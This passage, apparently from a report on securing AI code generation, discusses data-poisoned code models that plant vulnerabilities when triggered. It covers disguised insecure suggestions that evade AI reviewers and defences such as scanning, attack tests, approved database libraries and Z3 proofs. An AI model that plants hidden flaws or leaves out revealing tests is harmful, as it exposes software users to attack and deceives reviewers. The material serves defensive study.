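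CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters and recovered the right planted code from 81. It wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models. However, planted examples made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, a much larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. CodeScan also checks only for flaw types the user names in advance.

In 2024, researchers produced disguised insecure code suggestions that both rule-based scanners and the GPT models of the time missed. Yan and colleagues tested newer models on 150 samples made in the same way to get past GPT-4. Without a hint about the flaw, GPT-4 identified 12%, GPT-5 mini 95% and GPT-5.4 89%. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms. The improvement was also measured on disguises designed for an older model, and an attacker could design new ones to get past a current reviewer.

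### Tests, approved libraries and proofs

Other checks don't depend on a model's judgement. An attack test on the customer search would submit a name containing SQL and check whether the database returns records it shouldn't. Once the code is written, the trigger that led the generator to write it no longer affects the test result, unless the trigger also controls how the program runs.

Tests don't cover attacks that nobody thought to try. They also have to come from a trustworthy source, because a poisoned generator that writes its own tests may leave out the one that would expose the flaw. Roesner and Kohno show that bad tests can even reward insecure code.

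Requiring an approved library can remove the choice between safe and unsafe ways of writing an operation. For example, a company could forbid direct calls to `db.execute` and require all programs to use a function that accepts only fixed query text and separate values. A simple program can enforce this by rejecting every database call that doesn't go through the approved function, which is more robust than searching for known insecure patterns. One of the planted flaws in Yan and colleagues' test bypassed the standard function for building web pages in Flask, a Python framework, so such a rule might have stopped it.

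The library doesn't protect against flaws outside its scope. For example, the unfixed invoice function would pass because it uses fixed query text and a separate value. The library can also have a flaw of its own, which every program that uses it would share.

Proofs give the strongest assurance, but only for the property that someone has stated. Blain and Noiseux used the solver Z3 to find overflows, and a solver like this can also show that no input within given limits causes one. Even a poisoned model could write the proof, because a separate program checks each step and rejects a false one. However, a correct proof that `get_invoice` never mixes data with SQL would still leave one customer able to read another's invoices. Someone has to write down that this must not happen, and the proof must also cover the code that supplies `customer_id`.
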